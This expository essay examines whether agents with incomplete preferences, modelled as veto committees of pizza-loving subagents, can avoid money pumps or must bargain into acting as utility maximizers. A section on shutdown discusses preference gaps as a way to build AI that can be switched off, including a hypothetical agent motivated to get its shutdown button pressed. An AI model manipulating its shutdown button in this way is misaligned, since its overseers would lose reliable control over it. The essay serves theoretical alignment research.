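The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a related criticism of writers on AI risk who cite theorems to show that capable agents must maximize expected utility. According to Thornley, none of these theorems implies that agents that don't maximize expected utility will choose a strategy worse than another available to them. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, includes completeness among its conditions and doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does concern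 strategies that are worse than available alternatives. But it assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid such strategies.

### A larger pizza that the committee never reaches

The veto rule has a cost, which appears when Chang's offers run in the opposite direction. The committee now holds a small pepperoni pizza. A trader offers it a small mushroom and, if it accepts, will then offer a large pepperoni. The committee has three possible plans:

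| Plan | Final pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | small pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Accept only the first swap | small mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Accept both swaps | large pepperoni | 2 | 0 |

Accepting both swaps would give the pepperoni lover an extra unit and leave the mushroom lover no worse off. The committee would accept the large pepperoni if the trader offered it directly. But the pepperoni lover vetoes the first swap, which would leave it with no pepperoni, so the committee keeps the small pizza and misses a sure gain by its own standards.

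The problem remains even if the pepperoni lover looks ahead. Suppose it knows about the second offer and lifts its veto on the first. The committee then holds a small mushroom pizza, and the mushroom lover vetoes the swap to the large pepperoni because it would lose its only unit. This leaves the pepperoni lover with nothing, so if it foresees this as well, it will veto the first swap after all. The committee can get the large pepperoni only if each member gives way at a different step, and the veto rule gives neither of them a reason to do so.

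The committee would refuse the first swap no matter how large the pizza at the end was. *Why Subagents?* said that such a committee can't be exploited and doesn't throw away resources. The first claim is correct, but the second is correct only if passing up a guaranteed gain doesn't count as throwing something away. *Why Not Subagents?* withdraws the second claim.

Gustafsson gives a reason not to treat every missed gain as a sign of irrational preferences. In the example, someone who wants more money faces an endless series of offers, each of which adds to their winnings. They can stop at any point, but if they accept every offer, they have to return everything and pay a fee. Wherever they stop, accepting one more offer would have paid more, so they can't avoid missing a sure gain, even though there is nothing irrational about wanting more money.

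That example needs infinitely many offers, while the committee misses its gain with only two. A utility maximizer that knew both offers would end with whichever of the three pizzas it liked best, which would never be the small pepperoni. So the committee's failure is a disadvantage when an agent knows what it will be offered. It is a weaker criticism when the committee can't know that a second offer will follow, because then it can't tell that the first swap leads to anything better.

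### Never choosing something worse than a rejected option

Thornley proposed a policy that would let an agent keep the gaps in its preferences without being exploited by money pumps. The agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it previously turned down. Otherwise, it can choose either side of a gap.

In Chang's pump, an agent with this policy may swap its large pepperoni for the small mushroom. If it does, it will refuse the small pepperoni because it has already turned down the large one. It ends with either the large pepperoni or the small mushroom, and neither is worse than anything else it could have had.

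The policy also blocks Gustafsson's second pump. An agent that has refused the large mushroom won't take the small mushroom at the next offer, and it won't take the small pepperoni after refusing the large one. So refusing the first and third offers carries none of the risks that the rule of precaution is meant to avoid. The agent ends with either the extra-large pepperoni it started with or the large mushroom.

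When the agent can always keep what it holds, memory alone is enough to prevent a sure loss. The policy lets it swap only for an option that is no worse than anything it has turned down, and it refuses an offer only when it doesn't prefer that offer to what it already has. What it holds is therefore never worse than an option it rejected, even if it can't foresee any of the offers.

Not every decision lets an agent stand still, and then the policy might seem to force it to act against its own preferences. The policy could forbid one option and leave only another that the agent likes less. Thornley shows that this can't happen if the agent meets these conditions:

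- its strict preferences are transitive
- it knows in advance which choices it will face
- it can predict its own later choices and take them into account

In the simplest case, the agent can either take A or move on to a choice between B and C. If it moves on, at least one of B and C must be no worse than A, since otherwise the agent would have foreseen the result and taken A. Now suppose the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. This goes against the agent's preferences only if C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, which contradicts the requirement that at least one of B and C be no worse than A. The same reasoning extends to larger decision trees.

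The policy handles the missed gain less directly. An agent holding the small pepperoni hasn't turned anything down when the first offer arrives, so the policy as worded allows it to refuse. Thornley's answer is that if the agent knows it can later trade the small mushroom for a large pepperoni, it will make at least the first swap, because otherwise it would end up with a pizza worse than one it could have had. It may then keep the small mushroom or take the large pepperoni, since it has no preference between them, and either result avoids the missed gain. The policy doesn't help an agent that doesn't know about the second offer.

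### Choosing between whole plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, builds the comparison of plans into a choice rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every decision it might reach. The agent first discards every plan that is worse than another plan still open to it. If several plans remain, it follows one that was not worse than an alternative available earlier. Because the agent has no preference between the remaining plans, this second test never makes it choose something it likes less.

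In the committee's missed gain, the three plans lead to the small pepperoni, the small mushroom and the large pepperoni. The large pepperoni is better than the small one, so the agent discards the plan of refusing the first swap and may follow either of the other two. In Chang's pump, the plan that ends with the small pepperoni is worse from the start than keeping the large one. The second test still excludes that plan at the second offer, when the only alternative left is the small mushroom.

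Petersen adapts the rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rational preferences can be incomplete and intransitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next, the last is at least as good as the first, and at least one of these preferences is strict. This weaker condition is called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura.

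The usual rule for choosing with incomplete preferences rejects an option if the agent prefers another available one. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, also rejects any option that the agent considers exactly as good as a rejected one. Suppose an agent prefers a large pepperoni pizza to a small one and considers an olive pizza exactly as good as the small pepperoni, but has no preference between the olive pizza and the large pepperoni. It could choose the olive pizza under the usual rule but not under Bradley's. The two rules allow a veto committee the same choices, because its preferences are transitive. If it preferred the large pepperoni to the small one and considered the olive pizza exactly as good as the small one, it would also prefer the large pepperoni to the olive pizza.

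Petersen calls an agent *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An agent that knows all the outcomes and follows Dynamic Strong Maximality is opportunistic, because it can end up with any outcome that Bradley's rule would have allowed at the start, and no other.

Petersen extends the result to uncertain events. If an agent looks ahead and chooses its plan afresh at each step, the result holds as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If an agent instead reasons backward from its last decision, solving the problem separately for each option it might pick when it has no preference, the result holds without that restriction. Backward reasoning with Bradley's original rule isn't enough, because it compares only the options at each step and can overlook a better plan elsewhere in the tree.

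These results cover decision trees with finitely many plans, and agents whose preferences don't change as they move through the tree. Petersen also assumes precise probabilities, although some agents with incomplete preferences may have imprecise ones.

The agent also has to know what it might be offered. If it believes that accepting the small mushroom will end the trading, it may keep the small pepperoni and learn only later that it could have had a large one. Petersen attributes this mistake to the agent's ignorance, since a utility maximizer that was indifferent between the two small pizzas could make it too. That is a fair defence of agents that sometimes pick the small mushroom, but a veto committee will refuse it every time, whether or not it knows about the second offer.

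Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule protect the agent as a whole but, unlike a veto, they don't protect each member. If the agent starts with a small pepperoni pizza, both rules allow it to end up with a small mushroom pizza, which takes the pepperoni lover from one unit to nothing. This is acceptable by the agent's standards, because the agent has a gap between the two small pizzas, but a pepperoni lover with a veto would reject it.

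The committee could keep every member safe by voting on whole plans instead of single swaps. It would approve the plan of accepting both swaps, since no member would end with less than it has now. But once the committee held the small mushroom, the mushroom lover would want its veto back, so the plan works only if the members can bind themselves in advance. Wentworth and Lorell start from this point to argue that members would make deals, including when they don't know which offers will come. There is also disagreement about whether rules like Thornley's and Petersen's would gradually close an agent's gaps.

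### Should an option still count after it has gone?

Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule both let past options affect present choices. An agent choosing between a small mushroom pizza and a small pepperoni pizza may take either if those are the only pizzas it has ever been offered. But if it earlier gave up a large pepperoni to get the small mushroom, it must refuse the small pepperoni.

Gustafsson rejects this kind of dependence by appealing to *decision-tree separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. At the second offer in Chang's pump, the agent can't get the large pepperoni back by refusing the small one, and it has no preference between the two pizzas that remain.

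The veto committee's own rule is harder to classify. A committee choosing between the small mushroom and the small pepperoni keeps whichever it has. This respects separability if the current holding counts as part of the present situation, but not if only the final pizzas count.

Gustafsson considers the Conservative Approach, a close relative of Thornley's policy, under which an agent sticks to a plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality required this approach, it would block the pump against incomplete preferences, and that it never makes an agent choose against its preferences. The difficulty is explaining why departing from the plan would be irrational.

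Suppose that, in the series of four offers, the agent planned to keep its extra-large pepperoni and has reached the last offer, a small mushroom. When it made the plan, a large mushroom was also available, so it had a reason not to aim for the small one. The large mushroom is now gone, and the agent doesn't prefer the extra-large pepperoni to the small mushroom. Gustafsson sees no remaining reason why taking the small mushroom would be irrational.

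An agent might try to avoid exploitation by caring about its history, so that it regards "a small pepperoni when I could have kept a large one" as worse than an ordinary small pepperoni. Gustafsson replies that this treats a sunk cost as if it still mattered. The agent could also change its preferences after each choice so that it no longer wants to make the losing trade. But if an agent has to give up its original preferences to avoid exploitation, Gustafsson takes this as evidence that they were irrational.

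In an exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson identified Thornley's policy with the Conservative Approach. He added the further objection that safety from money pumps can't be the only reason to adopt the policy, because an agent could be just as safe with complete preferences.

Thornley replied that Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while the argument about AI concerns what advanced systems will actually do. Predicting that such systems will have complete preferences requires assuming that their choices won't depend on options they can no longer reach. Thornley doubts this assumption. An AI system could follow the policy even if it had no reason to reject the small pepperoni at the moment of choice. Most people let past commitments affect their choices, and an AI system might remember its past decisions better than people do.

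This reply is a convincing answer to the claim that capable agents must have complete preferences, because a system that keeps a record of its trades can easily let that record guide its next one. But the reply doesn't show that capable agents are likely to have incomplete preferences. Gustafsson's point about safety applies here too, since pressure to avoid losses could lead an agent either to adopt Thornley's policy or to complete its preferences.

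The table compares the three rules for an agent that can always keep what it holds.

| Rule | Sure losses | Missed sure gains | Memory | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | None | Possible, even if the committee knows the offers | Only what it holds now | None |
| Thornley's policy | None | None if the agent knows the offers | Every option it has turned down | Needed only to avoid missed gains |
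| Dynamic Strong Maximality | None if the agent knows the possible offers | None if the agent knows the possible offers | How its plans compared earlier | Needed to compare whole plans |

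## Would the members strike deals until they act as one?

Members of a veto committee can often do better by agreeing in advance to accept changes that one of them would otherwise block. An agreement covering every choice the committee will face would make it act as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Traders in a market can make and enforce such agreements, but it is less clear that the drives inside one agent can.

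### A market as a veto committee

Wentworth's main example of a real veto committee is a market. Traders can refuse any trade that would leave them worse off, so each has a veto over changes to their own holdings. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, in which Soares retells a conversation with Wentworth, describes a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, and two goods, peppers and mushrooms. A trader with p peppers and m mushrooms has this utility:

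- Alice: log₁₀ p + ½ log₁₀ m
- Bob: ½ log₁₀ p + log₁₀ m

Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Their utilities are logarithmic, so each extra pepper or mushroom is worth less to someone who already has many.

In the dialogue, the market price is three peppers for one mushroom, and an outsider offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The market accepts if Alice owns almost everything and refuses if Bob does, so an observer who knows only the price can't predict whether it will accept.

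The holdings in this example are wrong, although the sums that follow from them are right. The dialogue gives Alice 1.5 peppers for each mushroom and Bob six. At a price of three peppers, Alice stops trading when one more mushroom would add as much to her utility as three more peppers, which is at six peppers for each mushroom. Bob stops at 1.5 peppers for each mushroom. With the corrected holdings, both refuse the outsider's offer because it is only 2.5 peppers per mushroom.

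A better offer restores Wentworth's point. Suppose the outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms:

| Main owner | Peppers | Mushrooms | Utility before | Utility after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 120,000 | 20,000 | 7.230 | 7.255 | accepts |
| Bob | 30,000 | 20,000 | 6.540 | 6.477 | refuses |

Alice would give up half her mushrooms for about 49,700 peppers, but Bob would want at least 90,000.

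The two markets in the table contain different numbers of peppers, so an observer could tell them apart by counting the goods. A smaller trade avoids this problem. Suppose a market with 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms is offered 3,000 peppers for 1,000 of its mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, a mushroom is worth about 1.5 peppers to her and the market accepts. If Bob does, a mushroom is worth about six peppers to him and the market refuses. The goods and the offer are the same in both cases, so no utility function of the market's total holdings can predict both answers.

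Soares replied that total holdings are the wrong thing to look at. A market can reasonably treat a gain for Alice differently from a gain for Bob, so it might still have complete preferences over who owns what. Wentworth answered that the preferences would still be incomplete, because each trader would veto any trade made at their own expense.

### Gains from trades that someone would veto

The dialogue illustrates Wentworth's answer with two trades. In the first, Alice would lose one pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms, so Alice vetoes it. In the second, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms, so Bob vetoes it.

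Soares objected that sensible traders would accept both trades. Alice would then have two more peppers, and Bob would have the same number of mushrooms as before. If Alice gave Bob one pepper, each would be one pepper better off. They miss this sure gain by using their vetoes.

This solution needs a side payment, which Wentworth pointed out might not be possible. Soares then gave a second example, in which Alice and Bob can't trade with each other. They know the market will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob a dollar, and the other does the reverse. If each trader vetoes any loss, the market will refuse either offer. But if they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50, even though one of them will end up a dollar poorer.

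The same kind of deal works for the two pizza lovers. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the committee receives a small pepperoni or a small mushroom pizza. Someone then offers to swap it for a large pizza with the other topping. The committee has four possible policies:

| Policy | Pepperoni lover expects | Mushroom lover expects |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accept only the large mushroom | 0 | 1.5 |
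| Accept only the large pepperoni | 1.5 | 0 |
| Accept either offer | 1 | 1 |

The veto rule produces the first policy. An agreement to accept either offer doubles what each member expects to get. It also closes two of the gaps in the committee's preferences, because the committee now swaps a small pepperoni for a large mushroom and a small mushroom for a large pepperoni.

### How an agreement produces a weighted sum

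A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would make one member better off without making another worse off. In the pizza example, every policy except refusing both offers is Pareto-optimal. Each of these three policies maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Accepting either offer is best when neither member's weight is more than twice the other's. Otherwise, one of the two one-sided policies is best.

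This holds generally. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved it for an agent that serves several people and makes a series of decisions under uncertainty. The proof needs one assumption, that the agent can also choose between policies by lottery. It runs as follows:

1. Each policy gives every member an expected utility, so with n members we can treat it as a point with n coordinates. Call the set of all these points V.
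2. A lottery between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them. V is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points.
3. Take a Pareto-optimal point v\*. Let B be the set of all points that would be better than v\* for every member. B is convex too, and it has no point in common with V.
4. A flat surface can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. This means that there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, for which every point in B has at least as high a weighted sum as every point in V.
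5. None of the weights is negative. B contains points with arbitrarily high utility for any one member, and a negative weight would make the weighted sums of those points arbitrarily low.
6. Some points in B are as close to v\* as we like, so the weighted sum at v\* must also be at least as high as at any point in V.

The policy that gives v\* therefore maximizes the weighted sum.

Without lotteries, the result can fail. Suppose the committee must choose between a large pepperoni (2,0), a large mushroom (0,2), and a mixed pizza with 0.9 units of each topping. Neither large pizza is better than the mixed one for both members, so the mixed pizza is Pareto-optimal. But no weights make it the best choice, because the large pizza preferred by the member with the larger weight always has a higher weighted sum. If the committee can toss a coin between the large pizzas, each member gets one unit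 on average, and the mixed pizza is no longer Pareto-optimal.

Critch and Russell also state the converse: any policy that maximizes a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. This is true if every weight is above zero. If the mushroom lover's weight is zero, a large pepperoni pizza scores the same with or without added mushrooms, so the committee could refuse free mushrooms and still maximize the sum.

When the members have the same beliefs, the weighted sum of their expected utilities equals the expected value of a single function, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ. The committee then chooses like an ordinary utility maximizer with that function. Harsanyi's theorem reaches a similar conclusion but assumes that the agent already has complete preferences, whereas here the members only need to take every available joint gain.

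Real members might claim most joint gains but not all of them. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that Harsanyi's conclusion holds approximately when a decision maker's utility function violates the members' unanimous preferences only slightly. The function is still close to a weighted sum of their utilities. This result assumes that the decision maker already has a utility function, so it doesn't show that a committee that makes only some of the available deals has almost complete preferences.

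### One agreement or many

The weights can differ from one decision to the next. Suppose the committee faces two separate choices on the same day, and each member adds up its topping over both meals:

- At lunch, it chooses between a small pepperoni and a large mushroom.
- At dinner, it chooses between a small mushroom and a large pepperoni.

Suppose the pepperoni lover gets its way at lunch and the mushroom lover at dinner. The committee eats both small pizzas, and each member gets one unit. Each choice is Pareto-optimal on its own. The lunch choice maximizes a weighted sum that counts pepperoni more than twice as much as mushroom, and the dinner choice maximizes one that does the reverse. But if the committee had chosen both large pizzas, each member would have had two units.

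No single pair of weights leads to both small pizzas. To be sure of avoiding such losses, the members need one agreement that covers both meals. The same reasoning applies to a lifetime of choices. An agreement that covers every decision gives the committee a single utility function. A series of separate deals may not, because it can leave the committee with a different exchange rate for each decision.

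Even a single agreement may not determine the exchange rate exactly. In the coin-toss example, accepting either offer is the best policy for any weights between 1:2 and 2:1, so the agreement doesn't determine whether to swap a small pepperoni pizza for a slightly larger mushroom one. An agreement that covered more kinds of offer would usually narrow this range.

Wentworth objected in the dialogue that the members' utility functions don't determine the weights. If we multiply all of one member's utilities by ten, its preferences stay the same, but the sum changes. Soares agreed and said that the members also need a shared idea of what is fair. One candidate is a deal halfway between a member's best and worst possible deals, which stays the same however we scale the utilities.

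The problem is easier if both members value some resource, such as money, at a constant rate. If each has enough of it to pay for any change, they can transfer gains to each other, and the Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on a straight line. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining rules then lead to the same outcome, in which the total gain is as large as possible and split equally. The two pizza lovers have no such resource, because neither cares about the other's topping.

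### What can prevent a deal

The most basic obstacle is that the members may be unable to keep their promises. Suppose the coin gives the committee a small pepperoni pizza, and then a large mushroom is offered in exchange. The pepperoni lover would now lose a unit by keeping its word, so it would rather veto the trade.

Repetition can replace a binding contract if breaking the deal once would end it. With a new coin toss each day, the deal is worth half a unit a day to each member, so the pepperoni lover gains by giving up its one unit today if it expects more than two further rounds. Alice and Bob have a much stronger reason to keep their agreement, since the loser gives up only a dollar and a chance of about one in 500,000 that the offers will be repeated is enough. Soares also expects agents that follow *logical decision theory* to keep such agreements without a contract. These agents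 choose the policy that would be best to have, given that others who reason the same way will make the same choice.

Members may also misrepresent what they want. If the size of a side payment depends on how much a member claims to be losing, the member has a reason to exaggerate, and the deal may fail because the others won't give that much. Misrepresentation might be harder for drives in the same agent than for traders, particularly if the agent can inspect its own workings.

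Even members that know each other's preferences can fail to agree on terms. The pepperoni lover's favourite policy is to accept only large pepperoni pizzas, which gives it 1.5 units. If each member commits to approving only its own favourite policy, the committee falls back on the veto rule and each expects half a unit.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* is about such incompatible commitments. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed one remedy in 2022, in which the parties change how they would play out their conflict so that nobody does worse than before. Two countries that would otherwise go to war over a territory could hold a lottery for it, with each country's chance equal to its chance of winning the war. This requires each side to verify the other's commitment, and both to agree on what would have happened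 without a deal.

#### Differing beliefs

Members with different beliefs can still make deals, but the result may not look like a fixed weighted sum. Critch and Russell give the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

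If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. Both would prefer an agreement that works like a bet on the colour, where Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities can't carry out this agreement. If the weights are roughly equal, it splits the cake whatever the colour, and if they are very unequal, it always favours the same person. Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent must multiply each person's weight by the probability they had assigned to the agent's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Over many observations, the agent increasingly serves whoever made the better predictions.

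Bob also has no reason to honour the agreement once the cake turns out to be red, and Critch and Russell note that contracts of this kind depend on people upholding them after the bet is settled. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) adds that a similar bargaining scheme gives worse results than necessary if the agent knows more than the people it serves. Such an agent would do better to use its own probabilities for everyone.

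Drives within one agent may all rely on the same model of the world. If so, they have no differences in belief to bet on, and Critch and Russell's result gives each drive a fixed weight.

#### Differing patience

Members may also differ in how much they care about the future. Pitis describes an agent with one drive for work and another for play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but the play drive halves the value for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, and the work drive reduces this by only 10 percent a day. Adding the two drives' values gives these totals:

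- Always play: 1.00
- Always work: 3.00
- Play today, then always work: 3.20
- Play for two days, then always work: 3.18

The best plan is to play for one day and then work. But if the agent adds up the values again tomorrow, it will get the same totals and put off work for another day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan on the list.

To follow the best plan, the agent has to remember that it has already had its day of play. On the first day, tomorrow's play counts for 0.5 of its full value and tomorrow's work for 0.9, so by then the balance between the drives has shifted towards work. Pitis proved that a merged agent generally needs this kind of memory when its drives discount the future at different rates. The drives can still act as one maximizer, but only if the agent keeps track of how their relative weights have changed.

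#### Members too simple to negotiate

All these deals require members that can represent an agreement and act on it. Wentworth gives the pancreas and the thalamus, a region of the brain, as an example of members that can't. Both use ATP, a molecule that carries energy, but they can't agree to trade it with each other, even if a trade would benefit both.

Soares accepted this, and agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. He and Wentworth disagreed about how much this gap matters. Soares was concerned with AI systems powerful enough to transform the world, and expected them not to pass up free resources. Wentworth wanted a theory that also described bacteria, markets and people.

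Simple drives might not need to negotiate if the agent as a whole can do it for them. An agent that can examine its own preferences might notice that its drives keep blocking changes that would benefit them all over time, and adopt a policy that overrides the vetoes. This requires only one capable planner, but that planner must also have some reason to want the joint gains, and no member of a veto committee aims to help the others.

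### Wentworth's change of mind

After the conversation with Soares, Wentworth called the argument "a big update" in a comment under the dialogue and accepted it for markets of fairly intelligent agents. By 2023 Wentworth and Lorell had published *Why Not Subagents?*, and according to a comment now under the 2019 essay, both have changed their minds. The new argument, as the comment summarizes it, is that members that can make binding commitments should accept trades that leave them better off overall, and even out the gains later.

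Wentworth also concluded that if traders regularly miss joint gains, someone could make money by selling them contracts that capture those gains. Wentworth expected these contracts to look like insurance, with two traders promising in advance to make payments at prices other than the market price. If this is right, real markets have left such gains unclaimed for a long time, even though traders are intelligent and can sign contracts. This suggests that the pressure to make deals can take effect slowly.

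Wentworth's one reservation about advanced AI was that a system that began as a collection of weak drives might become more intelligent without its drives becoming better negotiators. Likewise, Wentworth suggested, if human values come from a market of weak inner agents, someone who wanted to improve their own mind might not choose to make each agent a better bargainer.

This reservation leaves open much of what the 2019 essay proposed. The deal argument shows what capable members would gain by cooperating, but not that making an agent more intelligent gives its members the ability or motive to cooperate.

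### Do gaps close as the agent chooses?

An agent's preference gaps might also close without any bargaining. In *trammelling*, they close gradually as the agent's earlier choices limit which later ones make sense. Petersen argued in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can take every sure gain it knows about without its gaps closing this way. The argument relies on Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule under which the agent compares whole plans and discards any that are worse than another.

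Petersen, following Bradley, distinguishes what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent does. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. From then on we can predict that it will eat hay, but its preferences didn't require this, and on another day it might go to the water.

In a discussion of the essay, Petersen used an example with the same structure as the lunch and dinner choices above. There are four possible plans:

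| Lunch | Dinner | Total pepperoni | Total mushroom | Does the rule permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pepperoni | Small mushroom | 1 | 1 | No |
| Small pepperoni | Large pepperoni | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Large mushroom | Small mushroom | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Large mushroom | Large pepperoni | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The rule excludes the plan with two small pizzas because the plan with two large ones is better for both members. The other three plans remain open, and an agent that has eaten a large mushroom pizza at lunch may still choose either pizza at dinner. Petersen concludes that complete preferences would not correctly predict the agent's behaviour. For example, if we treated the agent as indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom pizzas of any size, we would wrongly rule out some of these plans.

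The same table supports Wentworth's reply. If the agent eats a small pepperoni pizza at lunch, it must eat a large pepperoni at dinner, even though it has a gap between the large pepperoni and the small mushroom. Petersen doesn't count this as trammelling, because the agent never had permission to eat both small pizzas. Wentworth objected that, under this definition, the gaps close at the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that it then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

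The result about weighted sums gives some support to Wentworth's objection. If an agent's preferences are those of a veto committee and it can choose between plans by lottery, every plan that Petersen's rule permits is Pareto-optimal and therefore maximizes some weighted sum. So an agent that plans for a long and varied series of trades will act much like a maximizer with a particular exchange rate. But its preferences don't determine that rate, so two identical agents could follow different plans.

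#### Why the definition matters for shutdown

The disagreement matters because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to design AI systems that people can shut down. The system would have preference gaps between outcomes in which someone presses its shutdown button and outcomes in which nobody does. Ideally, it would then use no resources to influence whether the button is pressed, while still working hard to get the best result in either case. Wentworth argued that what matters for this purpose is the system's behavior, and that having a set of permitted plans does little to reassure us if the system picks one and then defends it.

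A commenter in the same discussion gave a harder case that is structured like the committee's missed gain. In it, an agent that follows Petersen's rule and knows about both offers accepts the first swap, from a small pepperoni to a small mushroom. If pepperoni stands for leaving the button alone and mushroom for pressing it, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed.

The veto committee refuses the first swap and leaves the button alone, but it misses the gain. So in this case, an agent can't both take every sure gain and refuse to move across the gaps in its preferences. Petersen replied that the choice rule is only one part of Thornley's design and that the other conditions are meant to stop the system from manipulating the button. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that met all the conditions would behave.

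#### Options the agent didn't foresee

Petersen accepts that some trammelling can occur when new options appear. Suppose an agent chooses a small mushroom pizza over a large pepperoni, believing the choice is final. It then learns it can swap the small mushroom for a small pepperoni. It must refuse, as at the second offer in Chang's money pump. An observer would see the agent consistently keep the mushroom pizza, as if it preferred mushroom.

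Petersen proved that this process has limits in decision trees without chance events. If the newly discovered choices lead only to outcomes that the agent already knew were available, no trammelling occurs. If they lead to new outcomes, the agent can still choose freely between options that it can't rank against each other, as long as no other option is better than any of them. With the four pizzas, it can choose either the large pepperoni or the large mushroom, however many decisions it faces.

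This protection is strongest when the options fall into separate groups, with rankings inside each group and none between them. The four pizzas form two such groups, and outcomes with and without a shutdown could too. Many veto committees lack this separation because their members can benefit from the same change. On Wentworth's original menu, the pizza with both toppings is better than either the pepperoni or the mushroom pizza, so Petersen's result doesn't guarantee that the gap between those two will last. If the committee could always get a pizza with more of both toppings, the result wouldn't protect any of its gaps.

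## What behaviour would reveal a veto committee from outside?

An observer can see which swaps an agent accepts and refuses, but not the drives behind them. The veto rule predicts specific patterns in those swaps, but most of them would also fit an ordinary utility maximizer with a penalty for switching. Four offers are enough to distinguish the two if the penalty is the same for every pair of options.

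### What the veto rule predicts

The committee of a pepperoni lover and a mushroom lover should behave as follows:

1. It refuses to swap a small pepperoni for a small mushroom, and it also refuses the reverse swap.
2. It still refuses if the pizza on offer is a large one.
3. Its final pizza depends on its first. If one copy of the agent starts with pepperoni and another with mushroom, the same offers leave them with different pizzas.
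4. Its accepted swaps never lead back to a pizza it gave up.
5. It accepts a larger pizza with the same topping straight away, without any extra inducement.

An agent that refused every offer would fit the first four predictions, so the fifth matters most for telling a committee from stubbornness. But refusing everything doesn't rule out every committee, because two members with exactly opposite rankings would also block every offer. A tester therefore needs to include some swaps that should be improvements by every suspected drive's ranking.

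How much sweetening the agent can resist depends on what its members want. The pepperoni lover won't give up its pizza for any amount of mushroom, but members that also care about money will trade for enough of it. Suppose one member values a pizza at $8 and the other at $12. The agent will pay at most $8 for the pizza, since the first member blocks anything higher, and it will sell for no less than $12, since the second blocks anything lower. Michael Mandler's *Introduction: Marginal Utility Matters*, the opening chapter of a book on economics without complete preferences, describes such agents as having a band of valuations, whereas the textbook consumer has only one.

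Records of an agent's choices have to include what it held at the time. The committee keeps a small mushroom when offered a large pepperoni, takes a large pepperoni in place of a small one, and keeps a small pepperoni when offered a small mushroom. Someone who read each choice as a preference would conclude that the agent prefers a small mushroom to a large pepperoni, a large pepperoni to a small one, and a small pepperoni to a small mushroom, which is a cycle. But the agent made only one swap, and it was an improvement. Mandler argues that economists misread people's status quo bias in this way when they equate choice with preference.

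### Choosing with nothing in hand

If an agent has neither of two small pizzas and must choose one, the veto rule doesn't determine which it takes. Letting it take neither doesn't settle the choice, because either pizza is better than none.

Gerasimou's *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias* (2015) uses an insurance example to distinguish an agent that already holds something from one that doesn't. One person has policy A and can exchange it for B or C. Another is uninsured and can buy any of the three. In Gerasimou's model, both have the same incomplete preferences. The insured person leaves A only for a policy that is better than A and no worse than anything else on offer. The uninsured person buys a policy only if it is better than at least one of the others and worse than none, and puts off the decision if no two policies can be ranked.

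In the pizza example, this model predicts that an agent with no pizza will put off choosing between a small pepperoni and a small mushroom. If the menu also includes a large pepperoni, the agent takes it, because it is preferred to the small pepperoni, while the small mushroom isn't preferred to either pepperoni. A different committee might choose at random in the same situation, or let one member decide.

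Choices made without a holding are therefore poor evidence about vetoes. The choices that *Utility Engineering* collected from language models were of this kind.

### Economists' models of the status quo

A gap in an agent's preferences doesn't by itself make the agent keep what it has. The agent could also swap at random, or follow Thornley's policy and refuse only what is worse than an option it turned down. Refusing to swap in either direction requires a further assumption, which Truman Bewley stated in 1986 in *Knightian Decision Theory*. Bewley dropped completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and added *inertia*, the assumption that an agent gives up the status quo only for an alternative it prefers.

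The title refers to Frank Knight, an economist who distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Suppose an agent cares only about its expected winnings and thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. This agent is a veto committee whose members all want money but assign different probabilities to rain. A bet that pays $10 if it rains and costs $10 if it doesn't is worth between −$2 and $2, so the agent turns it down, and it turns down the opposite bet for the same reason. If the prize for rain rises to $16, the bet is worth at least 40 cents at every probability in the range, and the agent accepts.

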